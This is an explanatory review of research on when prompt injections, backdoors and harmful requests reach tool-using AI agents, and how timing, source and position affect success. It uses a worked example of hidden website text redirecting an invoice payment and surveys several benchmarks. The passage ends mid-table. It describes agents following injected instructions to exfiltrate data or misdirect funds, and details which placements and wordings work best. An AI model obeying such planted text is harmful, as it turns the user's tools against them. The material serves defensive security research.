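# When an attack reaches an AI agent during a task, and why the timing matters

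## The moments in an agent's episode at which an attack can act

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by using tools. It may search the web, open files, query a database, send messages or move money, and it decides what to do next after each result. Much of the text it reads comes from people other than its user. An attacker who writes some of that text, or who has tampered with the model in training, can sometimes use the agent's tools against the user. Because an agent works in steps, an attack can reach it at the start of a task, in the middle or just before the last action. An agent with a memory can also carry an attack from one task into another. Security researchers study this timing because it may affect how often attacks succeed, how much damage they do and how often anyone notices them.

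### The agent's loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described a loop that many agents follow. The model writes a thought, which is text for its own use and changes nothing outside. It then takes an action, such as a tool call, and receives an observation, which is whatever the tool returns. Then it starts again. The model chooses each action *a*ₜ on the basis of its context *c*ₜ, which Yao and colleagues define as everything so far:

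*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

where each *o* is an observation. A sentence that the agent read at step 2 is therefore still in the context at step 11, and it can still affect what the agent does there.

A *step* is one action and the observation it returns. An *episode* is one run of the agent on one user request, from the request to the final answer or action. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "task execution", and *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "interaction". A *session* is a series of episodes that share one conversation history. *Persistent state* is whatever carries over from one episode to the next, whether conversation history, memory or saved skills.

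### Three ways in

The simplest attack is a harmful request from the user, who might ask an agent with access to a bank account to help with a fraud. The request always comes at the start of an episode, before the agent has acted, but the episode can come at any point in a session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) defines depth as the number of ordinary tasks the agent has completed before the threat appears. At a depth of zero, called a *cold start*, the agent has no earlier tasks in its history.

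In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides an instruction in content, such as a web page, an email or a database field, that the agent reads while working for an innocent user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attack works because the user's request and the retrieved content reach the model as one stream of text, and nothing in the architecture separates the two, as Shaw (2026) points out in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*. The attacker needs no access to the model or the conversation, only somewhere to write that the agent may later read. However, the attacker can't control when, or whether, the agent reads the instruction, because that depends on the agent's route through its task.

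A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when a particular trigger is present. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) distinguish triggers in the user's request from triggers in an observation the agent receives partway through the task. Even when the trigger is in the request, the harmful behaviour can begin several normal steps later. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) distinguishes more broadly between attacks at training time, which include backdoors, and attacks at inference time, when the finished model is running.

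### Five moments in one payment

An invented example will serve for all of this. A company's agent receives the request to pay a paper supplier's outstanding invoices once it has checked the supplier's details. It takes twelve steps:

- Step 1: it opens the email that came with the invoices.
- Steps 2 to 5: it reads four invoices.
- Step 6: it opens the supplier's website to confirm the company's details.
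- Step 7: it looks up the supplier in the company's own vendor database.
- Steps 8 and 9: it matches the invoices to purchase orders and adds up the total.
- Step 10: it drafts a transfer of $40,000.
- Step 11: it looks in the mailbox for late corrections.
- Step 12: it submits the transfer, after which it reports to the user.

Suppose an attacker wants the money and can edit the supplier's website. On Monday the attacker adds a line, invisible to human visitors, that directs payments to a different bank account. The line has not affected the agent yet. This step is *planting*, in which the attacker puts content, a changed state or a backdoor where it can later affect the agent.

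On Thursday the agent runs its task and opens the website at step 6. This step is *landing*, when the attacker's content or change first reaches the agent or the action it takes. *Exposure* means that the agent reads the attacker's content at some point in the episode. If the agent had skipped the website, there would have been no landing and no exposure. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of a viable injection point, which is a place where the attacker can write and from which the text can reach the agent's observations.

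Steps 7 to 9 go as they would have without the attack. At step 10 the agent fills in the attacker's account number. This is *activation*, when the attack begins to steer behaviour. It is the hardest of the five moments to pinpoint, because a model can lean towards an instruction before any action shows it. The *harmful action* comes at step 12, when the money leaves the account. Activation does not always lead to the harmful action. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, scores engagement with injected content separately from completion of the attacker's goal, since an agent may start pursuing that goal and then abandon it. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates attempting the attacker's task from finishing it, because some agents try but are not capable enough to succeed.

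*Detection* comes three weeks later, when the real supplier writes to ask where its money is, but it could have come earlier. The website's owner could have spotted the hidden line on Tuesday, or a control could have compared the account number with the vendor database at step 10. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that compares the agent's thoughts with its actions at every step, then compares the whole run with the user's request once the task is over. In the invoice case, a check after step 12 could still detect the attack but could no longer stop the transfer. The user could also detect it from the agent's report, if the report mentions that the agent found new bank details on a website. This is why Shaw treats concealment as part of the attacker's aim.

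*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides an attack into stages according to what the attacker has achieved, such as persistence across sessions, spread to other systems or theft of data. The five moments instead mark when things happened. Even an attack with a single malicious effect has all five, unless nobody ever detects it.

### The same attack at four points

The attacker could have aimed the same false bank details at other points in the task.

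| | Step 1 | Step 6 | Step 11 | A week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Email that came with the invoices | Supplier's website | Late "correction" in the mailbox | Note in the agent's memory |
| Landing | Step 1 | Step 6 | Step 11 | An earlier episode |
| Steps between landing and payment | Ten | Five | None | The rest of that episode, any episodes since, and today's first eleven steps |
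| Vendor database lookup (step 7) | Still to come | Still to come | Already done | Still to come |
| Hostile text among today's outside sources | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the attack lands at step 1, the agent has the false account number in its context for the whole task. The number could shape its work over ten steps, but the agent also sees the true number at step 7, and the conflict might expose the attack. If the attack lands at step 6, the lookup follows immediately. By step 11 the agent has finished checking and drafted the transfer, so the false correction has to change an existing draft, but little remains that could expose it. An attacker could also act at this point without any instruction, by altering the account on the drafted transfer after the agent has checked it.

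The last column needs some care, because the website text in the main example also sat waiting for days. The agent had not read it during that time, so it had been planted but had not landed. In the memory case, the agent read the attacker's text during another task last week and saved it as a fact about the supplier, so the attack landed last week and activates today. Today's request is harmless, and the record of today's outside observations contains nothing hostile. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* points out that this can defeat a defence that inspects only what the agent receives during the current request.

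### Two success rates and four factors

The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves the goal. The goal needs a precise definition. In the invoice task, an honest agent also calls the payment tool, so a test that counted every call to that tool as a successful attack would score the honest agent as compromised. Shaw therefore scores the arguments of the call, here the account number.

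The plain attack success rate does not distinguish between two kinds of failed attack. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) calls them "non-encounter", where the agent finishes before it reaches the injected content, and "resistance", where it reads the content but does not act on it. Only resistance is evidence that the agent can withstand the attack. The *conditional attack success rate* counts only the runs in which the agent read the injected content.

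Neither rate measures harm. For that, a product of four factors is useful:

**Expected damage = P(exposure) × P(follows, given exposure) × P(nothing stops it, given that it follows) × damage possible at the harmful action**

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having occurred, so multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent. The third factor covers anything that can prevent the harmful action after activation: a software block, a human approver, a change of course by the agent, or a failure to carry out the action. The damage term is the average loss over the runs in which the harmful action is completed. The product of the first three factors is the attack success rate, and the product of the second and third is the conditional rate.

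*AgentSecBench* (2026) breaks down the probability in a similar way. It bounds the risk of an unsafe executed action by combining the chance that a defence leaves the attacker's channel open, the chance that the model proposes a violation, and the chance that a validator misses it, but it does not supply the damage term. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, contrasts a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email with one that sends out a large amount of user data. Both count as one success in a success rate. *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling the risks of agents, traces the difference to the tools and permissions available to the agent. If the invoice agent could draft transfers but not submit them, the same injection would do much less damage.

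The same factors apply to the other two routes, with small changes. A user's harmful request has an exposure of 1 because the agent always reads it. For a backdoor, exposure is the probability that the trigger appears.

### Why "early" and "late" need a factor

Later timing can raise some of the four factors and lower others. Exposure tends to fall the later the attacker's content appears in the task, because the agent may finish before reaching it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model is more inclined to follow an instruction it meets early or late. An early instruction can influence more of the agent's later decisions, but it also competes with everything the agent reads afterwards. The chance that nothing stops the attack often rises when the content appears late, because fewer checks remain, unless the organisation has put its strictest check right before the payment.

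The damage an attack can do doesn't consistently rise or fall with later timing either. A late attack may arrive when a large transfer is ready to go, while an early one leaves more steps over which small harms can add up. Du and colleagues describe an injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service again and again. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service down.

Some invented numbers for the invoice task show how this can mislead.

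| | Lands at step 1 | Lands at step 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Follows, given exposure | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Nothing stops it, given that it follows | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Damage possible | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Attack success rate | 5.4% | 6% |
| Conditional attack success rate | 6% | 12% |
| Expected damage | $2,160 | $2,400 |

Whether the early or the late attack is worse depends on the row of the table. The early attack scores higher on exposure and on following, but the late attack does slightly more expected damage. Their plain success rates are nearly equal, but the late attack's conditional success rate is twice the early attack's.

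### Three things called timing

The words "timing" and "placement" also each refer to more than one measurement. One is the step in the episode at which the agent encounters the injection. Experimenters often set this through *injection depth*, the position in the expected order of tool calls of the tool whose output carries the injection. The agent may not follow this order, so an invoice agent that opened the website first would encounter a depth-6 injection at step 1.

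Calendar time is separate from the number of steps an agent takes. An injection can sit on a website for a year while the agent takes no steps, and all twelve steps of the payment might take a minute. Calendar time still matters, because the longer planted content stays up, the more time defenders have to find it and the more episodes might run into it.

An attack also has a position within a single document or tool result. The attacker's line could be at the start or end of the supplier's web page, and the agent would read it at step 6 either way. Mou and colleagues treat this position and the step in the trajectory as separate variables. An instruction in the last line of the email at step 1 is late in its document but early in the episode, and it may have been in the mailbox for a month.

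## Whether injected instructions work better early or late in a task

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether an injected instruction works better early or late in a task. Four of them varied when the agent reads the injection. Early injections succeeded more often in two of these. The third produced opposite results for two versions of the same model, and in the fourth, reading order made little difference. These results conflict less than they seem to, because moving an injection to a later step often changes other things. The agent may never reach that step, or the injection may sit in a source that the agent treats differently.

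### Success at five injection depths

Rashidi gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 20 office tasks, such as looking up meetings, summarising a financial report and checking someone's permissions. Each task had an expected sequence of three simulated tools, which returned prepared text, and the agent could take up to five turns. In each attacked run, Rashidi added an instruction to the output of only one tool. The instruction, disguised as an urgent official order, was to do something the user hadn't requested, such as send calendar data to an outside address. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's address, file path or other identifier appeared in the arguments of a tool call that takes an action, such as sending an email. That never happened in 20 runs without an injection.

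Every task ran once at each injection depth from 1 to 5.

| Injection depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Runs counted as exposed | 18 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Successful attacks | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 60% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Conditional attack success rate | 67% | 57% | 29% | 0% | 0% |

The plain success rate drops from 60% to zero within four steps, but this is weaker evidence that late injections fail than it seems, because the number of exposed runs drops too. In one task, the user asks what meetings they have this week. The expected sequence runs from the calendar to the contact list and the notes, but the calendar already answers the question, so the agent replies after one call. An injection in the contact list has no effect because the agent never opens it.

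The plain rate is exposure multiplied by the conditional rate, which gives 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 at depth 1, 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 at depth 2, and 0.35 × 0.29 = 0.10 at depth 3.

Almost all of the drop in the success rate between depths 1 and 2 comes from agents that finished before they reached the injection. If exposure had fallen to 35% at depth 2 but the agent had still followed two thirds of the injections it read, the success rate would have been 23%, close to the 20% that Rashidi measured. If exposure had stayed at 90% and only the share of read injections that the agent followed had fallen, the success rate would have been 51%.

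Between depths 2 and 3, however, exposure explains none of the fall from 20% to 10%, because seven runs count as exposed at each depth. The fall comes entirely from the conditional rate, but it is a difference of two runs.

### How far to trust the falling conditional rate

Rashidi takes the decline from 67% to 57% to 29% as a sign that depth protects an agent in a second way, besides lowering the chance of exposure. That may be true, but there were so few exposed runs that even the difference between 12 successes in 18 and 2 in 7 could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.18).

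In one of the two successes at depth 3, the injection arrived earlier than that label suggests. The agent was working on a calendar task and called the third tool ahead of its turn. The paper describes this call as the agent's first in one place and its second in another. Excluding this run leaves one success in six exposed runs at depth 3.

Rashidi also inferred exposure from the number of steps. An agent that made at least three tool calls counts as having read an injection at depth 3, whichever tools it called. If it called the first tool twice and never opened the third, it would be recorded as resisting text it never saw. Such errors make late injections look weaker than they are. A software bug also kept the injection from reaching the agent at five combinations of task and depth, so some of the missing exposure was not caused by agents finishing early.

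No attack succeeded at depths 4 or 5, but this is very weak evidence about late injections because only five runs got that far. Every task had three tools, so an agent could reach those depths only by making calls that the task didn't need. Testing late injections would require tasks that need a fourth and fifth tool.

There is also a selection problem, which Rashidi acknowledges. The agents still working at step 3 are mostly doing different tasks from those that stopped at step 1, so the conditional rates compare different mixtures of tasks. The four file tasks offer a better comparison because the agent has to search for a file and open it before it can answer. In those tasks, attacks succeeded twice at depth 1, three times at depth 2 and once at depth 3. Four tasks are too few to settle the question, but they don't show a steady advantage for the earliest position.

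Rashidi repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and no attack succeeded at any depth. At depth 1, Haiku answered directly without calling any tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so it never saw the injection. In the other 11, it used at least one tool and didn't follow the injected instruction. Rashidi suggests that the attack success rate for Haiku would rise towards GPT-4o-mini's if a deployment forced it to use tools, but those 11 runs don't support this. Because the rate was zero at every depth, the results also can't show whether injections work better early or late.

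The limit on turns made almost no difference. With limits of three, five and seven turns, injections at depth 1 succeeded in 60%, 60% and 65% of runs, and the rates at depths 2 and 3 stayed at 20% and 10%. (A summary diagram in the paper shows 10% for the three-turn limit at depth 1, but the full results and the underlying counts show 60%.) Most agents stopped once they had an answer, well before the limit. The wording of the injection mattered more. At depth 1, a plain request succeeded in 25% of runs and one that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 75%, although exposure hardly changed.

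### Longer tasks and later screens

In tasks with more steps, an injection can arrive later. Mou and colleagues tested seven models on 87 tasks that averaged 15.56 steps, in simulated systems such as a hospital's patient records. They identified the pieces of writable text an agent would read during each task, then put the injection in the earliest, the second earliest or a random one, keeping the style of attack the same. Injections at the earliest point consistently had the highest success rates. This style of attack was also strong enough for differences to show, with success rates in the main benchmark ranging from 31% for the small open model Qwen3-4B to 76% for GPT-4.1.

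However, the earliest and second-earliest points are different fields in the data. In a hospital system, one might be a patient's medical history and the other a note on an appointment. An agent may treat instructions in these fields differently regardless of when it reads them, and one field may fit the user's request better than the other. Mou and colleagues didn't swap the fields, so their result shows that the earliest available field is a good place for an attack, but not that this is because it comes first.

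The comparison also doesn't include a point that is reliably late. The second-earliest field could come only a step or two after the earliest, and a randomly chosen field can be anywhere in the task, including the earliest. The rates also don't distinguish agents that resisted the injection from agents that never read it. Mou and colleagues picked fields that agents had read in harmless runs, but an agent may take another route once an attack is present, and it has more chances to do so before reaching a later field. An early injection also leaves the agent more steps to complete the attacker's job, which matters because the benchmark measures success by the system's final state.

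*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. It compared early and late injections on replicas of a messaging service and an email client, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. An early injection appeared in the agent's first screenshot, for example as the first email in the inbox. A late one appeared only in later screenshots, for example as the last email. Late injections worked better against Sonnet 3.5, and early ones against Sonnet 3.7.

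In the main tests, attacks on Sonnet 3.5 succeeded in 51% of messaging runs and 45% of email runs, and attacks on Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 46% and 37%. Low success rates are therefore not hiding the effect of timing. If the reversal is real, the direction of that effect depends on the model, even between two versions from the same company. The reversal might not be real, because the two platforms supply less than a quarter of the benchmark's 306 cases.

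Differences in how far models scroll could also contribute to the reversal. One of the email tasks asks the agent to summarize the whole inbox. An agent that stops scrolling too soon never sees the last email, and Cao and colleagues count that run as a failed attack. A model that scrolls further would look more vulnerable to late injections than one that stops early, even if both followed the same share of the injections they read. The published rates can't rule this out.

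### Shuffling the reading order

In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of reading order from the effect of the source. They used one workflow task that requires an agent to read four sources: a code-review comment on GitHub, a message on Slack, a wiki page on Confluence and a ticket on Jira. They rewrote the user's request for each of the 24 possible orders without changing its purpose. They tested each order with the injection in each of the four sources, at three positions within the source and with five attack goals, making 1,440 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Every source came first, second, third and last equally often.

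They also measured exposure directly by checking whether the exact text of the injection appeared in what the agent had retrieved. The table gives conditional attack success rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| When the agent read the injected source | Conditional rate | Which source held the injection | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% (4.4–10.4) | Slack | 6.9% (4.7–10.1) |
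| Second | 3.5% (1.9–6.2) | GitHub | 5.8% (3.9–8.8) |
| Third | 5.4% (3.4–8.7) | Confluence | 4.1% (2.4–6.9) |
| Last | 4.9% (3.0–7.9) | Jira | 1.4% (0.4–4.8) |

The rates do not rise or fall steadily with reading order, and Guo and colleagues conclude that order matters less than source. This is the cleanest design of the four, but GPT-5.4 followed so few injections that any effect of order would have been hard to detect. In the wider workflow tests, injections meant to leak database results never succeeded from any source. Those meant to cause sabotage or unauthorised changes succeeded only from Slack, at 7% and 3% respectively. In many of the 1,440 runs, the injection probably had almost no chance of succeeding wherever it came in the order.

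The rate for sources read first is nearly twice the rate for sources read second. The intervals overlap and are consistent with either no effect or a real halving. The experiment is good evidence against a large difference in percentage points for this model, task and wording, but it can't show that order is irrelevant for a model that follows half of the injections it reads, as GPT-4o-mini did at Rashidi's first two depths.

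Low rates are common in newer models. Guo and colleagues tried the same fixed injection on eight agents, and GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed it in at most 2.6% of exposed runs in any domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 67% of exposed runs in coding and 65% in workflow tasks. A model that resists one fixed text may still follow a stronger attack. An attacker model that the team trained against GPT-4o succeeded against GPT-5.4 in a third of 30 new cases, though three standard templates had failed in all 30. A reading-order test with stronger attacks might therefore show effects that this one could not.

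### Recency

Language models often give extra weight to the last thing they read. Each tool result arrives at the end of the context, so an injection is the newest text when the agent reads it, whether that happens at step 1 or step 11. If the agent can do what the attacker wants immediately, recency gives neither an early nor a late injection an advantage.

Rashidi lists recency as one possible reason late injections are weaker, arguing that they sit further from where the model responds. That seems mistaken for a model that responds right after each tool result.

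The difference comes afterwards, because an early injection moves further back in the context with every new result and may have lost influence by the time the harmful action becomes possible. In the invoice task, false bank details from step 1 have ten steps of other material after them by the time of the payment, while a false correction at step 11 is still the newest text. Most of Rashidi's attacks asked for something the agent could do at once, such as sending an email, so they didn't test whether an early injection loses influence.

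*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) provides more direct evidence about distance. The experiment tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on banking and Slack tasks and changed only the layout of the context. The newest tool result normally comes almost at the end. Placing the block of tool descriptions after it left the injection about a quarter of the way through the context. The attack success rate fell from 48% to 29%, although the injection arrived at the same point in the task. The unusual layout itself could explain some of that fall, but the result fits the idea that an injection becomes less effective as more text follows it.

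In the normal layout, 29% of the agents that complied did so in the same step in which they read the injection, and the rest did so later. Even in a short episode, this delay often leaves time for later text to weaken an early injection.

### Commitment to the user's task

Rashidi's preferred explanation for why agents resist late injections better is "context saturation". By the third step, the agent has read two ordinary tool results, which give it a clear idea of the job. It can weigh a sudden order to send data elsewhere against what it has learned. At the first step, it has only the user's request to weigh against the attacker's instruction.

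Some of Guo and colleagues' results fit this account. When GPT-4o read an injection and the attack failed, the model had ignored the instruction in 81% of cases and explicitly refused it in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 67% and refused it in 33%. In most failed attacks, then, the agent seemed to carry on with its work, which might be easier when its task is well established.

They also found that longer coding tasks were harder to attack. GPT-5.4 followed 23.8% of the injections it read when the request contained one piece of work, 12.2% when it contained two or three, and 10.7% when it contained four or five. The additional legitimate work appears to compete with the injection. However, this compares requests of different lengths, not early and late moments in the same task. The agent knows about all the work from the start, and the short tasks also differ from the long ones in other ways.

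Commitment may also help an attacker whose instruction looks like part of the job. In one of Rashidi's file tasks, the user wants a summary of a financial report. The agent searches for the report, opens it, and finds an injected instruction that the data must also go to a regulator. Forwarding a report is close to what the agent is already doing, and the attack succeeded at both depth 1 and depth 2. In another task, the user wants to send a thank-you email to a team, and the injected instruction is to secretly copy an outsider. That attack failed at every depth.

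Cao and colleagues likewise found that agents were more likely to adopt an injected task when it resembled the user's own. The same pattern appeared as early as 2023 in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, where most models resisted irrelevant injected instructions better than relevant ones. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote up to a fifth of an injection's text so that it mentioned the user's calendar task. Across six models, successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210.

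So the agent's progress through a task could work in either direction. It may make an interruption easier to ignore and a plausible extra step harder to recognise. The experiment that Rashidi proposes would help here: insert harmless tool results before the injection while keeping the task, source and wording the same. None of the four experiments did this. (Whether routine work changes an agent's response to a harmful request from its own user is a separate question.)

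### Trust in the source

Guo and colleagues' larger finding is that an injection's success depends on where the attacker writes it. They put the same injection in different files of a coding project and measured how often GPT-5.4 followed it after reading it. When the instruction was to list every file and save the list for later collection, GPT-5.4 followed it 86% of the time in the README, the file that introduces a project, 61% in a to-do list, 30% in data files and 19% in code files. Averaged over their attacks, injections in the two documentation files were 2.6 times as effective as those in code and data files. They call this a "trust region effect", meaning that an agent behaves as if some parts of its surroundings deserve more trust than others.

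That makes sense, since a README often contains instructions that a programmer should follow, while a spreadsheet of temperatures doesn't. But the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. Every coding request began by asking the agent to look around the project and skim any setup notes, requirements and documentation before starting. The user had in effect told the agent to take those files seriously and encouraged it to read them early. The coding results therefore can't separate the effect of source from the effect of timing, and neither can Mou and colleagues' comparison. The shuffled workflow task avoids this problem, and the gap between Slack and Jira remained in that task, though it was only a few percentage points.

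The most effective source for an injection varies between agents. In tool-use tasks, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to text in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to shared documents and calendar entries. Agents also read some sources more often than others. In coding tasks, Gemini opened the README and the to-do list in fewer than 5% of runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. When it did read the documentation, it often followed the injection. A success rate calculated across all runs would therefore make those two files look safe for Gemini, but they would be risky if a user asked it to read the documentation first.

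In one test by Korgul and colleagues, injections succeeded far more often in the source the agent read later. Agents had to find out whether a job candidate could work in the European Union, using a copy of LinkedIn from REAL, an existing set of website replicas for testing agents. The agent had to click on the candidate's name in the main feed and then check the profile. An injection succeeded in 4% of runs when it was in a random feed post, 9% when it was in the candidate's own post, and 52% when it was in the profile's "About" section. The rate for the "About" section rose to 59% when the user told the agent to look there.

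Injected instructions in feed posts did much worse than those on the profile, even though the agent sees the feed first, probably because the agent expected to find the answer it was looking for on the profile. These figures come from three open models and count every run, including any in which the agent never read the post. Even so, a gap of this size suggests that an attacker gains more by placing instructions in text the agent needs than in text it sees first.

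Guo and colleagues measured this advantage for GPT-4o by keeping the wording fixed and moving the injection from a random source to the kind of source that had worked best in earlier tests. The conditional success rate rose from 39% to 77% on tasks the attacker hadn't seen before. For attack goals it hadn't seen before, the rate rose less, from 26% to 35%. Simply ranking sources by past success worked about as well as asking GPT-5.4 to choose one, and worked better in tool-use tasks.

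### Position inside one tool result

An injection's position in a document has a more consistent effect than the step at which the agent reads the document. Guo and colleagues placed the same text at the start, middle and end of each source and measured the conditional success rate.

| Domain and model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Workflow, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
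| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |

Injections placed at the end work best in every row, though in coding the advantage is too small to matter. Mou and colleagues found the same tendency when they moved an injection among the fields of a single tool response, with the highest success rates in the last field. The 2023 robustness study had already reported the same pattern for text passages, where the less robust models did worst when the injection came at the end.

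Recency explains the advantage of the last position in a tool result more easily than it explains differences between steps. The last line of a tool result is the last thing the model reads before it chooses its next action, whether at step 1 or step 11. Mou and colleagues' findings that the earliest field and the last position both favour the attacker are therefore compatible.

The format of the tool result also matters. Mou and colleagues found in their tests that injections succeeded much more often in free-form text than in structured formats such as JSON, which label each piece of data. They suggest that the labels make it clearer where data begins and ends. That explanation is a guess, but developers can change the format without predicting when an attack will arrive.

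### Sanitising only the first tool result

A tool result can be sanitised with a filter, often a second language model, that removes instructions before the agent reads it. Filtering every result adds one check per step. Rashidi proposes filtering only the first result, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini happened at depth 1. That single check would cover 67% of the successes. For tasks that involve files, he would filter the second result too.

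The 67% figure depends on how Rashidi distributed the attacks, with 20 at each depth, including the two depths that no task required. Real attackers have no reason to spread their attacks evenly, and one who knew about the filter would avoid the first result. In the file tasks, this would not reduce the attacker's success, since injections succeeded in three of four tasks at depth 2 and only two of four at depth 1. Rashidi recognises this problem and describes an attacker who aims for the deepest result that the agent is likely to read.

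The results for individual tasks allow a rough estimate of how much the filter would help against an attacker who can write in all the tool results. Fifteen of the 20 tasks were vulnerable at some depth, but only five were vulnerable at depth 2 or 3, and one of those was the calendar task in which the agent called the third tool early. If the filter caught every injection in the first result, the number of vulnerable tasks would therefore fall from 15 to four or five. This estimate also assumes that the attacker doesn't try better wording. Rashidi didn't build or test the filter.

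The estimate also depends on short tasks. GPT-4o-mini often stopped after one call, so the first result was the only one. In a task with 15 steps, the same filter could leave 14 results unchecked. Mou and colleagues also recommend stricter checks in the first few steps, because early injections worked best in their tests. Their results don't justify skipping checks on later steps.

Many attackers control only one website, so they can't choose how far into a task the agent will read their instructions. The defender often can't predict this either, so a filter that checks only the first result protects against the attack only if the agent opens that website first.

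*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes a similar problem with defences that rely on training the model. An earlier method, SecAlign, trained models to ignore injections on examples in which the injection always came at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore instructions in that position, so it returned nothing when a legitimate user request appeared there. The revised training put the injection at the end in 45% of the examples and at the beginning in another 45%, which reduced the model's reliance on position.

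A developer who can't filter everything could choose what to filter by its source rather than by step. In the invoice task, filtering only the first result would clean the email at step 1 but miss the supplier's website at step 6 and the false correction at step 11. All three need filtering because outsiders can write to them. The company's own vendor database could go unfiltered if outsiders can't change its contents.

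## Harmful requests at the start of a session and after routine work

Filtering tool results does nothing when the harmful instruction comes from the agent's own user, so the outcome depends on whether the agent complies. Sun and colleagues found that compliance depends heavily on what the agent did earlier in the session. The seven open models they tested were more likely to help with a harmful request when it opened the session than when it came after ordinary tasks, a difference they call the "cold-start safety gap". Other studies have found that some earlier turns make a model more willing to do harm, so a long history isn't protective in itself.

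### The SODA benchmark

Sun and colleagues measured the gap with a benchmark called SODA (Safety Over Depth for Agents). It has 16 simulated environments, such as a bank account, an email client and a hospital portal. Each environment has three to eight tools and five scenarios. Each scenario has 20 ordinary tasks and five threats, for a total of 400 threats. An ordinary task might be to check a balance or pay an electricity bill. The threats include deleting audit logs to hide unauthorised access and cancelling the health benefits of an employee who complained of discrimination.

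In each test, the agent first completes between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks from the same scenario, calling the tools and reading their results. The user's next request is the threat. Each threat appears at eight session depths, so the test compares the same requests after different histories. Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether the agent took a harmful action or meant to, and the safety rate is the share of threats for which the agent did neither.

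| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 5 | Depth 20 | Share of the gain reached by depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% | 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% | 48% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% | 68% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 77% |
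| Gemma-4-26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% | 80% |

Most of the gain usually comes early. Six of the seven models had made at least two thirds of their gain by the fifth task, while the seventh, Qwen3-4B, had made only about half. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.7% to 38.8% after a single task.

The effect is more even across models when measured as the proportional drop in unsafe runs than as the gain in percentage points, which ranges from 9 to 52. Between depths 0 and 20, unsafe runs fell from 94% to 42% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 8% for Gemma-4-26B, a drop of about half in both cases. They also fell by about half for Llama-3.3-70B and the two Qwen3 models, and by about a third for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-4B.

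The judge could have exaggerated the gap, because it read the whole conversation and could see how much ordinary work had come first. Random variation is a less likely explanation, because Sun and colleagues ran everything three times and the standard deviations were below two points.

### A result about users, not injections

In SODA, the harmful request comes from the user, so the result doesn't show that injected instructions work better at the start of a session. Session depth also counts whole episodes, whereas the step where an injection lands is a position within a single episode.

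Suppose an employee asks the invoice agent to pay a supplier that doesn't exist. The request comes at depth 0 if it opens the session, or at depth 20 if the agent has already handled 20 genuine payments. At either depth, false bank details on a real supplier's website would reach the agent at step 6 of the payment, and SODA doesn't test whether depth changes how the agent treats them.

### Replacing parts of the history

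To find out what in the history raises safety, Sun and colleagues replaced the earlier requests, the agent's earlier replies, or both. The table gives safety rates for five of the models after 20 earlier exchanges of each kind.

| Earlier exchanges | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (depth 0) | 6% | 24% | 44% | 53% | 83% |
| Real requests, real replies | 58% | 62% | 72% | 67% | 92% |
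| Real requests, stock agreeable replies | 90% | 86% | 71% | 72% | 90% |
| Real requests, random replies | 92% | 80% | 85% | 76% | 94% |
| Real requests, empty replies | 50% | 75% | 72% | 60% | 89% |
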